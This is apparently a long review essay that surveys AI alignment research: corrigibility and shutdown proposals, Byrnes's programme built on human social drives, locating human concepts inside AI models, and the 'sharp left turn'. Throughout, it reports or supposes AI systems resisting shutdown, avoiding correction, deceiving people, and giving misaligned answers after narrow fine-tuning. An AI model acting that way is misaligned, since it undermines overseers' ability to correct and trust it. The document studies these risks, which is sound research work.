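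That answer is reasonable, but the property is narrow. If a plan that makes more widgets at every length also happens to cut the wire to the button, the agent will cut the wire. It also has no reason to tell anyone that its goal is wrong. And it would have to keep these preferences through any changes it makes to itself, which is the problem Abram Demski works on.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites their work and Thornley's, presents a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown test. Such tests could show whether a training method changes how today's models behave, although Harms's point about the first dangerous system would still apply.

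John Wentworth and David Lorell, who are funded by grants, suggested a different design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*. They split the agent into two subagents that must agree on what to do. One judges every plan as if nobody will press the shutdown button, and the other as if somebody will. Neither gains by influencing the button, since each treats its position as fixed. However, one of the two always reasons from a false assumption. If a person reaches for the button, the subagent that assumes nobody will press it must find some other explanation, and its plans may depend on that explanation. The proposal also specifies an agent assembled from parts, and nobody knows how to train a large network to contain those two subagents and no others.

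Max Harms at MIRI proposes Corrigibility as a Singular Target (CAST), in which an AI would treat itself as a flawed tool and try to help its principal, a particular person or group, find and fix the flaws, rather than merely tolerate being switched off. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower its principals to guide, correct and control it. Harms argues that this target leaves the AI no other goal to protect and is much simpler than human values, so developers have less to get exactly right.

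Jeremy Gillen, who debated Max Harms in *AI corrigibility debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that attempting Harms's proposal, CAST, would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early try. After conversations with Gillen, Wentworth and another reader, Harms published a list of problems, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, and wrote there that parts of the proposal are bad or at least need a serious update. He still thinks corrigibility is the best target available. Without experiments, it is hard to tell which flaws would matter in practice.

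One flaw in Harms's proposal from the start was that a corrigible AI must not manipulate its principal, but nobody has a rigorous definition of manipulation. As a stopgap, Harms would penalise any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He admits that this discourages even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that the problem is worse, because plain facts can change what a person wants. After Harms replied, Byrnes allowed that he might have overstated the point.

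Byrnes has a deeper reason for doubt. People usually distinguish advice from manipulation by asking whose free will a decision traces back to. If I press a button because Bob lied about what it does, we say that Bob caused it. But every decision has causes, and an AI that models a person very well will see them all, which leaves no basis for the distinction. One possible answer is that useful concepts can depend on an observer's ignorance. Temperature is an example, since someone who knew the speed of every particle would not need it. Demski has tried a similar approach to agency, which he ties to whether an observer can predict where someone will end up but not how they will get there. Byrnes answers that a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then pursues them ingeniously, still passes that test.

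He also considered an AI that informs people but has no preference about what they end up wanting. He thinks it would be useless for explaining something new and counterintuitive, because a good teacher has to care whether the student understands. He currently guesses that there is no definition that would be useful for the kind of AI he studies.

Arb Research estimated that between one and ten people work full-time on corrigibility theory, with a similar number on more practical corrigibility work. Corrigibility would solve a large part of the pessimists' problem, because it would give humanity the second attempt they expect it not to get. So far, researchers have produced a proof about idealised agents, a grid-world experiment and several designs, but no tested way to make a large network corrigible.

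### Borrowing human motives

Byrnes's own programme starts from the fact that some people are kind and honest even when they could get away with being unkind or dishonest. He trained as a physicist, and the Astera Institute has supported his research since August 2022. Arb Research estimated that one to five people work full-time in this area and named only him. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains the model of the brain behind the programme. A learning subsystem acquires knowledge and skills over a lifetime, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the rewards that determine which goals the learning subsystem develops.

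Byrnes points out that if somebody builds an AI on the same plan as the human brain, programmers will be able to write any reward function into its source code. He expects the obvious choices to produce a ruthless system that lies and schemes once it is capable enough. Human reward functions mostly don't make people behave this way, so he has spent years working out which parts of them produce compassion and respect for norms.

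Byrnes described two such parts in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and it develops into pride and a self-image that people want to live up to. Humans also have reversed versions of these rewards, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights, and he would leave those out.

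Sympathy Reward alone is subject to Goodhart's law. A powerful AI that wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to counteract this, because a person who takes pride in respecting others does not drug them against their will. Byrnes hopes that an AI with a mixture of motives, some about outcomes and some about what kind of agent to be, will not push any single measure to its extreme.

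At the end of 2025, Byrnes's biggest worry was that decency depends on a balance of power. People may behave well because they might always get caught, and a superintelligence would face no such risk. In *Notes*, he argues both sides in a dialogue with himself. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the imagined opinion of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash into approving of them. Byrnes concludes that some motives do survive extreme differences in power, but that they arise only under certain conditions.

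He also fears that the desire for outcomes will slowly win. An AI that respects social norms but wants humans to be blissful might shift the norms a little at a time until they permit the heroin. He answers that Sympathy Reward overrides everything if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so some strength in between should be useful and safe. He concedes that this argument doesn't identify the right strength. It also assumes that the useful and safe ranges overlap, which a pessimist would dispute.

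The same problem arises in training. If people keep labelling the AI's conduct as honest or dishonest and the AI keeps learning from the labels, new technologies will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what people meant, and the AI will follow the labels. If people stop labelling to avoid this, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and what it learned from the old labels will no longer apply. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no alternative.

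The plan Byrnes currently likes best is to build an AI that cares about finding out what is true and telling people, even when they would rather not hear it. It would study the danger from other AIs and explain the options to humans, who would decide what to do. Byrnes thinks pride in honesty could develop in two ways. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine, or because he loved wine first and came to admire others who do. An AI that learned honesty the first way would probably learn to look honest, since that is what earns approval. So he prefers the second, in which an inborn dislike of confusion grows into pride in being clear and truthful. He thinks his own scrupulousness developed this way, and admits that this may be part of the appeal.

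Byrnes ranks corrigibility below his own plan. He argues that a helpful assistant motivated by people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one motivated by their eventual approval will brainwash them. That is a fair criticism of an AI that learns helpfulness from approval, but it does not apply to Thornley's agents, whose preferences do not depend on anyone's opinion. Byrnes also writes that he hates his own plan and expects it to fail.

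*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives may be quite alien as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever it has a real chance to go rogue. This standard is less demanding than requiring human-like motives, and it would make alignment easier for developers who can anticipate those chances. It helps less with a system that invents technologies nobody foresaw, which is the kind Byrnes expects.

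Of the three programmes, his addresses the pessimists' problem most directly, because it concerns what goal to give a system that will become far more capable than its makers. It also assumes a kind of AI that may not be the kind that gets built. For 2026 he aimed to write pseudocode for a reward function and a training environment, or else to make progress towards a proof that no solution exists. In July he still described the choice of code as unsolved.

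## Who works on finding human concepts inside an AI's model of the world?

To write Byrnes's Sympathy Reward as code, a programmer has to know which of the AI's thoughts represents a friend being happy. The AI learns its concepts during training, in whatever form helps it predict, and they come without labels. Any goal that mentions people, harm or honesty raises the same problem, called ontology identification.

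The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, popularized one version of this problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting researcher's account, explains it with the example of a bank that trains a model to predict what its security camera will show and uses the predictions to prevent robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict that the footage will look normal, even though it has inferred that the footage no longer matches what is happening in the building. The problem is how to get the model to report what it has inferred.

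Training the model to answer questions about the vault would not reliably solve this, because bank staff would have to mark the answers and they know the vault mostly through the camera. A model that reports what is in the vault and one that reports what someone watching the footage would believe both get full marks unless something fools the staff, in which case the staff mark the wrong answer as right. Extra cameras help only until a burglar, or the AI itself, can fool all of them. ARC has since changed its agenda and now tries to predict networks' behaviour from their internal structure.

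Most alignment work at AI companies assumes that this problem will not be serious. Arb Research loosely estimated that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models' outputs until they look right. It said this work assumes, among other things, that the model learns "a fundamentally humanish ontology", which may well be true. Only a handful of theorists are trying to prove when two minds must share a concept, though several academic groups measure whether different networks share concepts.

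### Natural latents

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of one part of the world don't matter far away, and that a short summary usually covers those that do. He proposes that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, developers might be able to find the part of an AI that works like a goal and replace it with the AI's own concept of what its users value, an approach described in the Shallow Review entry on this research.

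Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two distant chunks of gas in the same container. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
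- Redundancy: it is possible to work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of the gas comes close to meeting both. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and someone who knows the temperature can't use the positions of the molecules in one chunk to better predict the positions of those in the other.

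Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are connected. They may have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice is a human with a natural latent and Bob is an AI, anyone who knew the value of the AI's latent could in principle calculate the value of the human's.

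The proof has two directions. First, Alice can work out her latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it determines hers. In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by being told X₁ again. He can also use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if she can work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

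Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias p, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 1,000 flips. If you know the bias, one batch doesn't help you predict the other, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Either batch also gives a good estimate of the bias, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is at most about 0.016, so the bias nearly satisfies redundancy too.

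Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a coarser concept, which is the side that came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side it was, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left (not knowing the result of one fair flip is 1 bit). According to the theorem, someone who knows only the bias then has uncertainty of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits.

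"Which side came up more often" is easy to recover, but it explains little of what the batches have in common, which comes to about 3.9 bits. Alice could record the share of heads more precisely, with roughly these results:

| What Alice records about the first batch | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the second batch | Shared information it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
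| Which tenth the share of heads falls in | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Which hundredth the share of heads falls in | 2.8 bits | under 0.1 bits |

No amount of rounding makes both errors small. For alignment, though, the top row may be the one that matters. To find a human concept in an AI's model, people need a concept that is easy to recover from either part of the world, and AI latents that explain the connection between the parts well. The human concept doesn't have to explain everything, so a coarse one, such as whether someone is alive, should be easier to locate than a precise one.

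The theorem also suggests looking for a latent that connects distant parts of the world, since it is more likely to be about the money in the bank than about the footage. If the money is gone, the cash count and the next day's ledger are both short, and either would be enough to find out. The look of the footage leaves no such trace in the ledger. But the theorem only establishes that the AI's latents determine the human concept. It gives no method for calculating the concept from them, and the calculation could be very hard. Similarly, a long ledger encrypted with an ordinary cipher still determines how much money is missing, but nobody could work it out in practice without the key.

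### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many concepts at once. Demski's *Condensation* explains it with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The clerks' only aim is to minimize the amount of text they have to fetch.

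Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and either "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A desk with a separate notebook for each word needs 2 bits in each, one for the topic and one for the choice of word, so a visitor who asks about the first two words has to read 4 bits. A better desk puts the topic in a notebook tagged with all three words and keeps 1 bit in each word's own notebook. The same visitor then reads 3 bits, which is the minimum. A desk therefore gets a better score if its notebooks reflect the fact that the words share a topic.

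Eisenstat proved that two sets of notebooks contain roughly the same information under the same tags if both come close to the minimum for every combination of questions. This requires reading each notebook together with the more widely tagged ones that go with it. A natural latent is the special case in which a single shared notebook holds everything the observations have in common. Condensation also allows hierarchies, such as a notebook for a whole book and others for its chapters.

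Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what agents can have in common when there is no single correct way to describe the world. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this view, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of concepts.

Demski also describes weaknesses in the theory. Some data can't be organised at anything near the minimum cost. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and its results depend on an artificial rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. In *Condensation and Relevance*, he adds that in the version of the theory for written records, recording one coin flip takes a whole bit however biased the coin is. A desk that answers questions about single flips therefore gains nothing from a notebook on the bias. The problem disappears if the questions are about batches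 of flips, or if the cost of a symbol can vary.

One reader of Demski's review asked why condensation should give any hope of understanding AI systems. The reply was that the theory gives some evidence that different minds organise the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they do under certain conditions. The reader remained pessimistic, saying that mathematical theories for alignment tend to be too general, rest on questionable assumptions and offer no help with important matters such as how much computation is needed. The theorem's value depends largely on how often its conditions hold.

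Eisenstat is working on this. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he proposes looser conditions that would still guarantee that two descriptions agree. He gives an example using biased dice, but wants less artificial ones. He also describes a case where concepts don't match one to one. Two people each summarise a random walk, a path in which each step is decided by a coin flip, by noting its position at a few moments. If they choose different moments, no single entry in one summary corresponds to an entry in the other, but a few entries from one together give a good estimate of each entry in the other. Human and AI concepts might be related in this way. A search for the one part of a network that means "harm" would then fail even though the network contained the information.

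Kirchner's post appears to be the first attempt to calculate a condensation score for real networks. He ran 50,000 short pieces of text through small language models and extracted candidate concepts with several methods. One of these, a sparse autoencoder, describes a network's activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It got 86% of the way to the perfect score on artificial data with known concepts. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, followed by principal component analysis, an older statistical method, and then randomly chosen features.

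On a task where the model had to recognise a repeated word from a list of 50, principal component analysis scored best. The sparse autoencoder had split the single concept "which word is it?" into separate features for "gym", "pen" and so on. So the score can detect when a popular method splits a concept badly. However, Kirchner had not tested the theorem itself, which would mean checking whether two high-scoring descriptions of the same network contain the same concepts. He thinks this would be fairly easy.

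### Factored space models

Locating the concept of "harm" in a network means relating the activity of a very large number of individual neurons to one large-scale quantity that they determine. The standard mathematics of cause and effect handles this badly. It represents variables as points in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the arrangement of the arrows is supposed to show which variables are independent of each other.

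For example, a shop owner pays a bonus that depends on her mood and on the shop's total takings for Saturday and Sunday. Knowing each day's takings doesn't help predict the bonus if the total is already known, and knowing the total doesn't help if each day's takings are already known. No causal graph can represent both of these facts without also implying that the bonus is independent of the takings.

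In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues replaced the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, called factors. In the shop, these could be Saturday's takings, Sunday's takings and the owner's mood. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The total's history is the two days' takings, and the bonus's history is those takings and the owner's mood. The total comes before the bonus because the bonus's history contains the total's history. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor, and a similar definition covers independence when a third variable is known.

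Their main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. This excludes variables that are independent only because the probabilities happen to have particular values. For example, whether two fair coins match is statistically independent of how the first one lands, but not if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time. The two variables are not structurally independent because they share a factor, the first coin.

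Garrabrant devised the framework, and Eisenstat developed some of the ideas that led to it. It is further from being a tool for finding concepts than natural latents and condensation are. It provides a language for describing neurons and concepts together, but doesn't specify which concepts an AI will form. Any set of data has a trivial model with a single factor, so somebody still has to find an informative one. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying such ideas to neural networks, but leave that for later.

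### Whether different networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. For their main evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then checked whether each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. With 1,000 pairs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. The overlap grew as the models became more capable.

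Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises some scores by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, so the best match will score well by chance. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

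After the correction, the trend towards global similarity, which is based on the distances between all items, largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

Several groups have challenged or refined this in the past few months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), by You and colleagues, compares minimum spanning trees, which are the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, and argues that models share some global structure as well. Koepke and colleagues compared neighbours again with larger test sets, and the overlap fell sharply. They concluded that models share only coarse structure.

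Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, re-examined all of these results on dozens of vision and language models. They traced at least part of the collapse to the larger sets. A terrier photo's ten nearest neighbours may be any dogs in a set of 1,000 photos but will be almost identical terriers in a set of a million, so the models have to match on much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the set, the overlap between models stayed nearly stable. They also found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' spanning trees connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the older measure.

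They also dispute the correction that removed global convergence. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, it changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. But the similarity expected by chance in the best-matching pair of layers varies with the model, so correcting the best match can remove a real trend. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend for language models kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally, but the evidence for shared neighbourhoods has held up well.

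These findings are encouraging for anyone hoping to find human concepts in AI systems, but the evidence is indirect. The models in these studies learned from photos that people chose to take and sentences that people wrote, so they may resemble each other because they all resemble us. That would be encouraging for current models, but a system that learns mostly from its own experiments might not resemble us. Two models can also both place a photo of a hospital close to a photo of an ambulance without either having a usable concept of harm.

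Two other papers are closer to the pessimists' concerns. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors thought to make networks converge, such as size and training, also make them more similar to human brains. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that predict the consequences of actions, as an AI pursuing goals would need to do. However, academics mostly study the subject for other reasons, such as building models that handle both text and images, so any benefit to alignment will be partly a side effect.

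### Errors, alien concepts and changing concepts

A small average error can hide large errors in rare cases. In the coin example, almost all of the 0.058 bits come from coins with a bias close to one half, for which the second batch is hardly better than a guess. Nobody chooses the coin to cause trouble, but a powerful AI pursuing its own version of a human concept could steer the world towards the cases where the two versions differ, as Goodhart's law would predict. Batches of 100,000 flips would reduce the error to about 0.006 bits. Wentworth and Lorell also advise treating many observations as two large groups, because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate parts grows. Larger batches make the borderline cases rarer, but an AI that searches hard enough could still find them.

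The theorem also covers AIs whose concepts are completely alien, a possibility that a pessimist might raise, because it places almost no restrictions on Bob's latent. The AI's concepts only have to explain how the two parts of the world are connected. The AI also has to make the same predictions as people, but only about those two parts, which is plausible for everyday matters that people already predict well. Wentworth and Lorell add that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concepts before they hear the words.

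The theorem's guarantee covers only natural latents. Temperature is one, but it is much less clear that human concepts such as fairness or consent are. Agents would also still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, and that is most of the original problem for the bank.

Finally, an AI's concepts will change as it learns, which is part of Byrnes's dilemma about when to stop labelling its conduct. Wentworth and Lorell reply that Newton's concepts still work wherever his predictions were accurate, even though general relativity replaced his theory of gravity. They show that a natural latent will survive a change of theory if the old theory was right about both parts of the world and the new one explains how they are connected. So people could check in advance whether a concept is likely to last. This result doesn't cover concepts that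 depend on false predictions, such as phlogiston in chemistry. For those, people would have to decide what they want the AI to care about instead.

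## Who studies whether capabilities could outrun alignment in a sudden jump?

An AI whose abilities grew very quickly could do things its developers had never considered, and goals that had worked in familiar situations might then fail. Soares called this the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, and wrote that any workable alignment plan would probably have to deal with it.

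### Soares's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without specific training in its most impressive feats.
2. It will do so because good thinking has a common structure. Many different tasks teach the same lessons, so a system that comes close to this structure tends to keep improving.
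3. Nothing similar pulls the system's goals towards the ones its developers intended, because it can reason well in the service of almost any goal.
4. A system that reasons well will see the use of staying switched on, which works against any trained habit of accepting shutdown.
5. So when its abilities generalize, the good behaviour that developers saw in training will not.

Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games. The AI follows objectives stated in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game and answers moral questions correctly, so the developers conclude that alignment is easy. Then its abilities grow rapidly. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking still applies, but it starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving people when that helps.

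Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it worked by giving them hunger and sexual desire, since they couldn't reason about reproduction. Modern humans can, yet they use condoms to have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, their machines far exceed other animals in speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. This is a single case, and natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers can anticipate the problem. Soares grants that foresight gives developers a better chance, but he sees little hope in their current proposals.

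He also admits that people who doubt the argument now will probably doubt it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects is already available. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might too, though he can't specify the levels in advance.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later separated the essential claims from the optional ones. The essential claims are that abilities generalize to many domains, alignment methods that used to work stop working, and people fail to intervene. They treat as optional the claims that all abilities rise together and that they rise in a discrete jump. People might fail to intervene because the change is too fast to notice, or because they notice but can't solve the problem in time, so even a change that took two years could be disastrous.

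They also proposed ways such a jump could happen. An AI that writes notes to itself could accumulate knowledge without further training until it passed some critical point. Gaining one missing skill might unlock many others. An AI that came to understand its own situation, including how its training works, could suddenly make much better use of abilities it already had.

### Whether goals or abilities generalize further

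Some researchers think alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue that it is usually easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to plans far beyond human skill, and ask people when it was unsure.

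Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reconciles the two sides partly by asking how closely people supervise the AI. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They generate ideas, select the ones that make sense and build on them. An AI that could carry out this whole process alone would keep creating situations that its training never covered. Byrnes points out that humans have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons although their brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years.

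In Byrnes's analogy, a demigod called Ev designs humans with sensible drives, tests them in prehistoric Africa and returns today. She finds them playing video games, and taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Ev might still be fairly content, since humans are numerous and most still want children, but she would be surprised. Developers who monitor their AI closely could correct such surprises as they arise. Byrnes doubts that people will stay involved at every step, and he leans pessimistic. He expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years long, but thinks people will waste that time.

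In early 2025 Byrnes judged that public models could not yet learn significantly in this open-ended way. He expected AI to do best where something outside it can judge its answers, as proof checkers do in mathematics. Developments since then mostly fit this distinction, and abilities have so far risen unevenly. OpenAI's models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, covers work that is harder to check. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

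### Goals that survive self-modification

An AI that rewrites itself has to judge whether its successor will keep its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 why this is hard for an agent that acts only on proofs. Let S be the statement that some action is safe, and let □S mean that the agent's axioms prove S. The successor uses the same axioms and takes the action when it has proved S. To approve the successor, the agent would try to prove □S → S, meaning that if the successor can prove the action safe, it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, the axioms prove □S → S only if they already prove S. So an agent that could trust its successor's proofs in general could prove every statement, including false ones.

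James Payor found a small result about reasoning of this kind. If the axioms prove □(□x → x) → x, then they prove x. Whenever x is true, □x → x is also true, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x, or in symbols, □x → □(□x → x). Combined with the assumption, this gives □x → x. Because the axioms prove □x → x, they also prove □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives x.

For example, let x be "everyone in this group cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it can prove that the group will cooperate whenever the group's cooperation is provable. Payor's lemma then guarantees that they all cooperate without having to simulate one another.

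Payor turned to an agent's successors in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Roughly, the agent proves that proofs of safety will exist at later steps, rather than proving safety directly. The agent therefore doesn't have to infer that something is safe because a proof says so, which is the inference Löb's theorem blocks. In effect, the people who chose the axioms have to make that inference instead, by trusting that whatever the axioms prove is true.

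Abram Demski wants results for agents that are uncertain even about logic and judge a successor by probabilities. Such results would help an agent keep a goal it already has. In Soares's story, however, training has already produced the wrong goal, so an AI that preserved its goals perfectly would keep the wrong one.

### Abrupt changes during training

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains how learning can be abrupt even when data arrives steadily. It scores each kind of solution a network could learn at roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and lower scores are better. The learning coefficient λ is small for solutions that work across a wide range of weights and large for those that need precise weights. A learner that follows Bayes's rule gives each solution a probability proportional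 to e^(−score).

Suppose a network could learn either a crude rule or a precise one. The precise rule's average error is 0.01 lower, but its learning coefficient is 10 higher. It becomes the better choice when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, where n is the number of examples, which happens at about 9,100. The learner still gives the crude rule 99% of the probability at 8,600 examples but gives the precise rule 99% at 9,650, even though the examples added in between are no different from the earlier ones.

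Real networks don't follow Bayes's rule exactly, so researchers have to check whether the theory describes them. The main alignment group doing this is Timaeus, some of whose people helped found Sequent. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about three million parameters for 50,000 steps and estimated its learning coefficient during training. The estimates divided training into five stages, which matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases. Between about steps 8,500 and 17,000, it developed a mechanism for continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text.

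Researchers outside Timaeus have studied a more dramatic case called grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They showed it 30% of the possible pairs. It memorized these within about 1,400 passes through the data, but it did badly on the other pairs until after about 9,400 passes, when it improved quickly. The mechanism for addition had been forming gradually inside the network since it finished memorizing.

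A jump in behaviour can therefore follow a long, measurable build-up, which offers some hope of detecting a sharp left turn in advance. But Nanda and colleagues could measure the build-up only because they had already worked out how the finished network adds. Nobody has a comparable account of the abilities Soares worries about. These experiments also track ability but not alignment.

### Trained goals in new situations

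Several of the Google DeepMind researchers who analysed Soares's argument also tested whether trained goals carry over to new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues rewarded agents in a grid world for collecting apples and penalized them when monsters attacked. Agents could also pick up shields, and an attack on a shielded agent destroyed both the monster and the shield. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agents got rid of the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed.

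The reward was correct throughout, but the agents learned to value shields for their own sake, and the short episodes did not distinguish this from valuing them as protection. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps or more switched to apples once the monsters were gone. More varied training fixed the problem only because it included the situation in which the two goals differ. Soares expects an AI to reach situations that nobody thought to include in training.

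Training a language model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a small set of selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

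This result is worrying because it suggests that a small fault in training may not stay small. It also gives optimists some support, because if a bad character can spread from narrow training, a good one may too. Among the many follow-up studies, Arb Research lists papers from OpenAI on the internal features that control this misalignment, and several on "inoculation prompting", which asks the model for mild misbehaviour during training so that its behaviour does not become worse in general.

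These experiments give good evidence that ability can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. But only the situation or the training data changed, and the systems did not become much more capable, so the experiments don't show whether a large rise in ability would itself break a goal that had held until then.

### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a large body of text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for 13 OpenAI models, using text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

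The cause may be fairly ordinary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions possible flaws in the data. OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the early part of the curve but happened too early to explain a break in 2026.

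Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still gain ability 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

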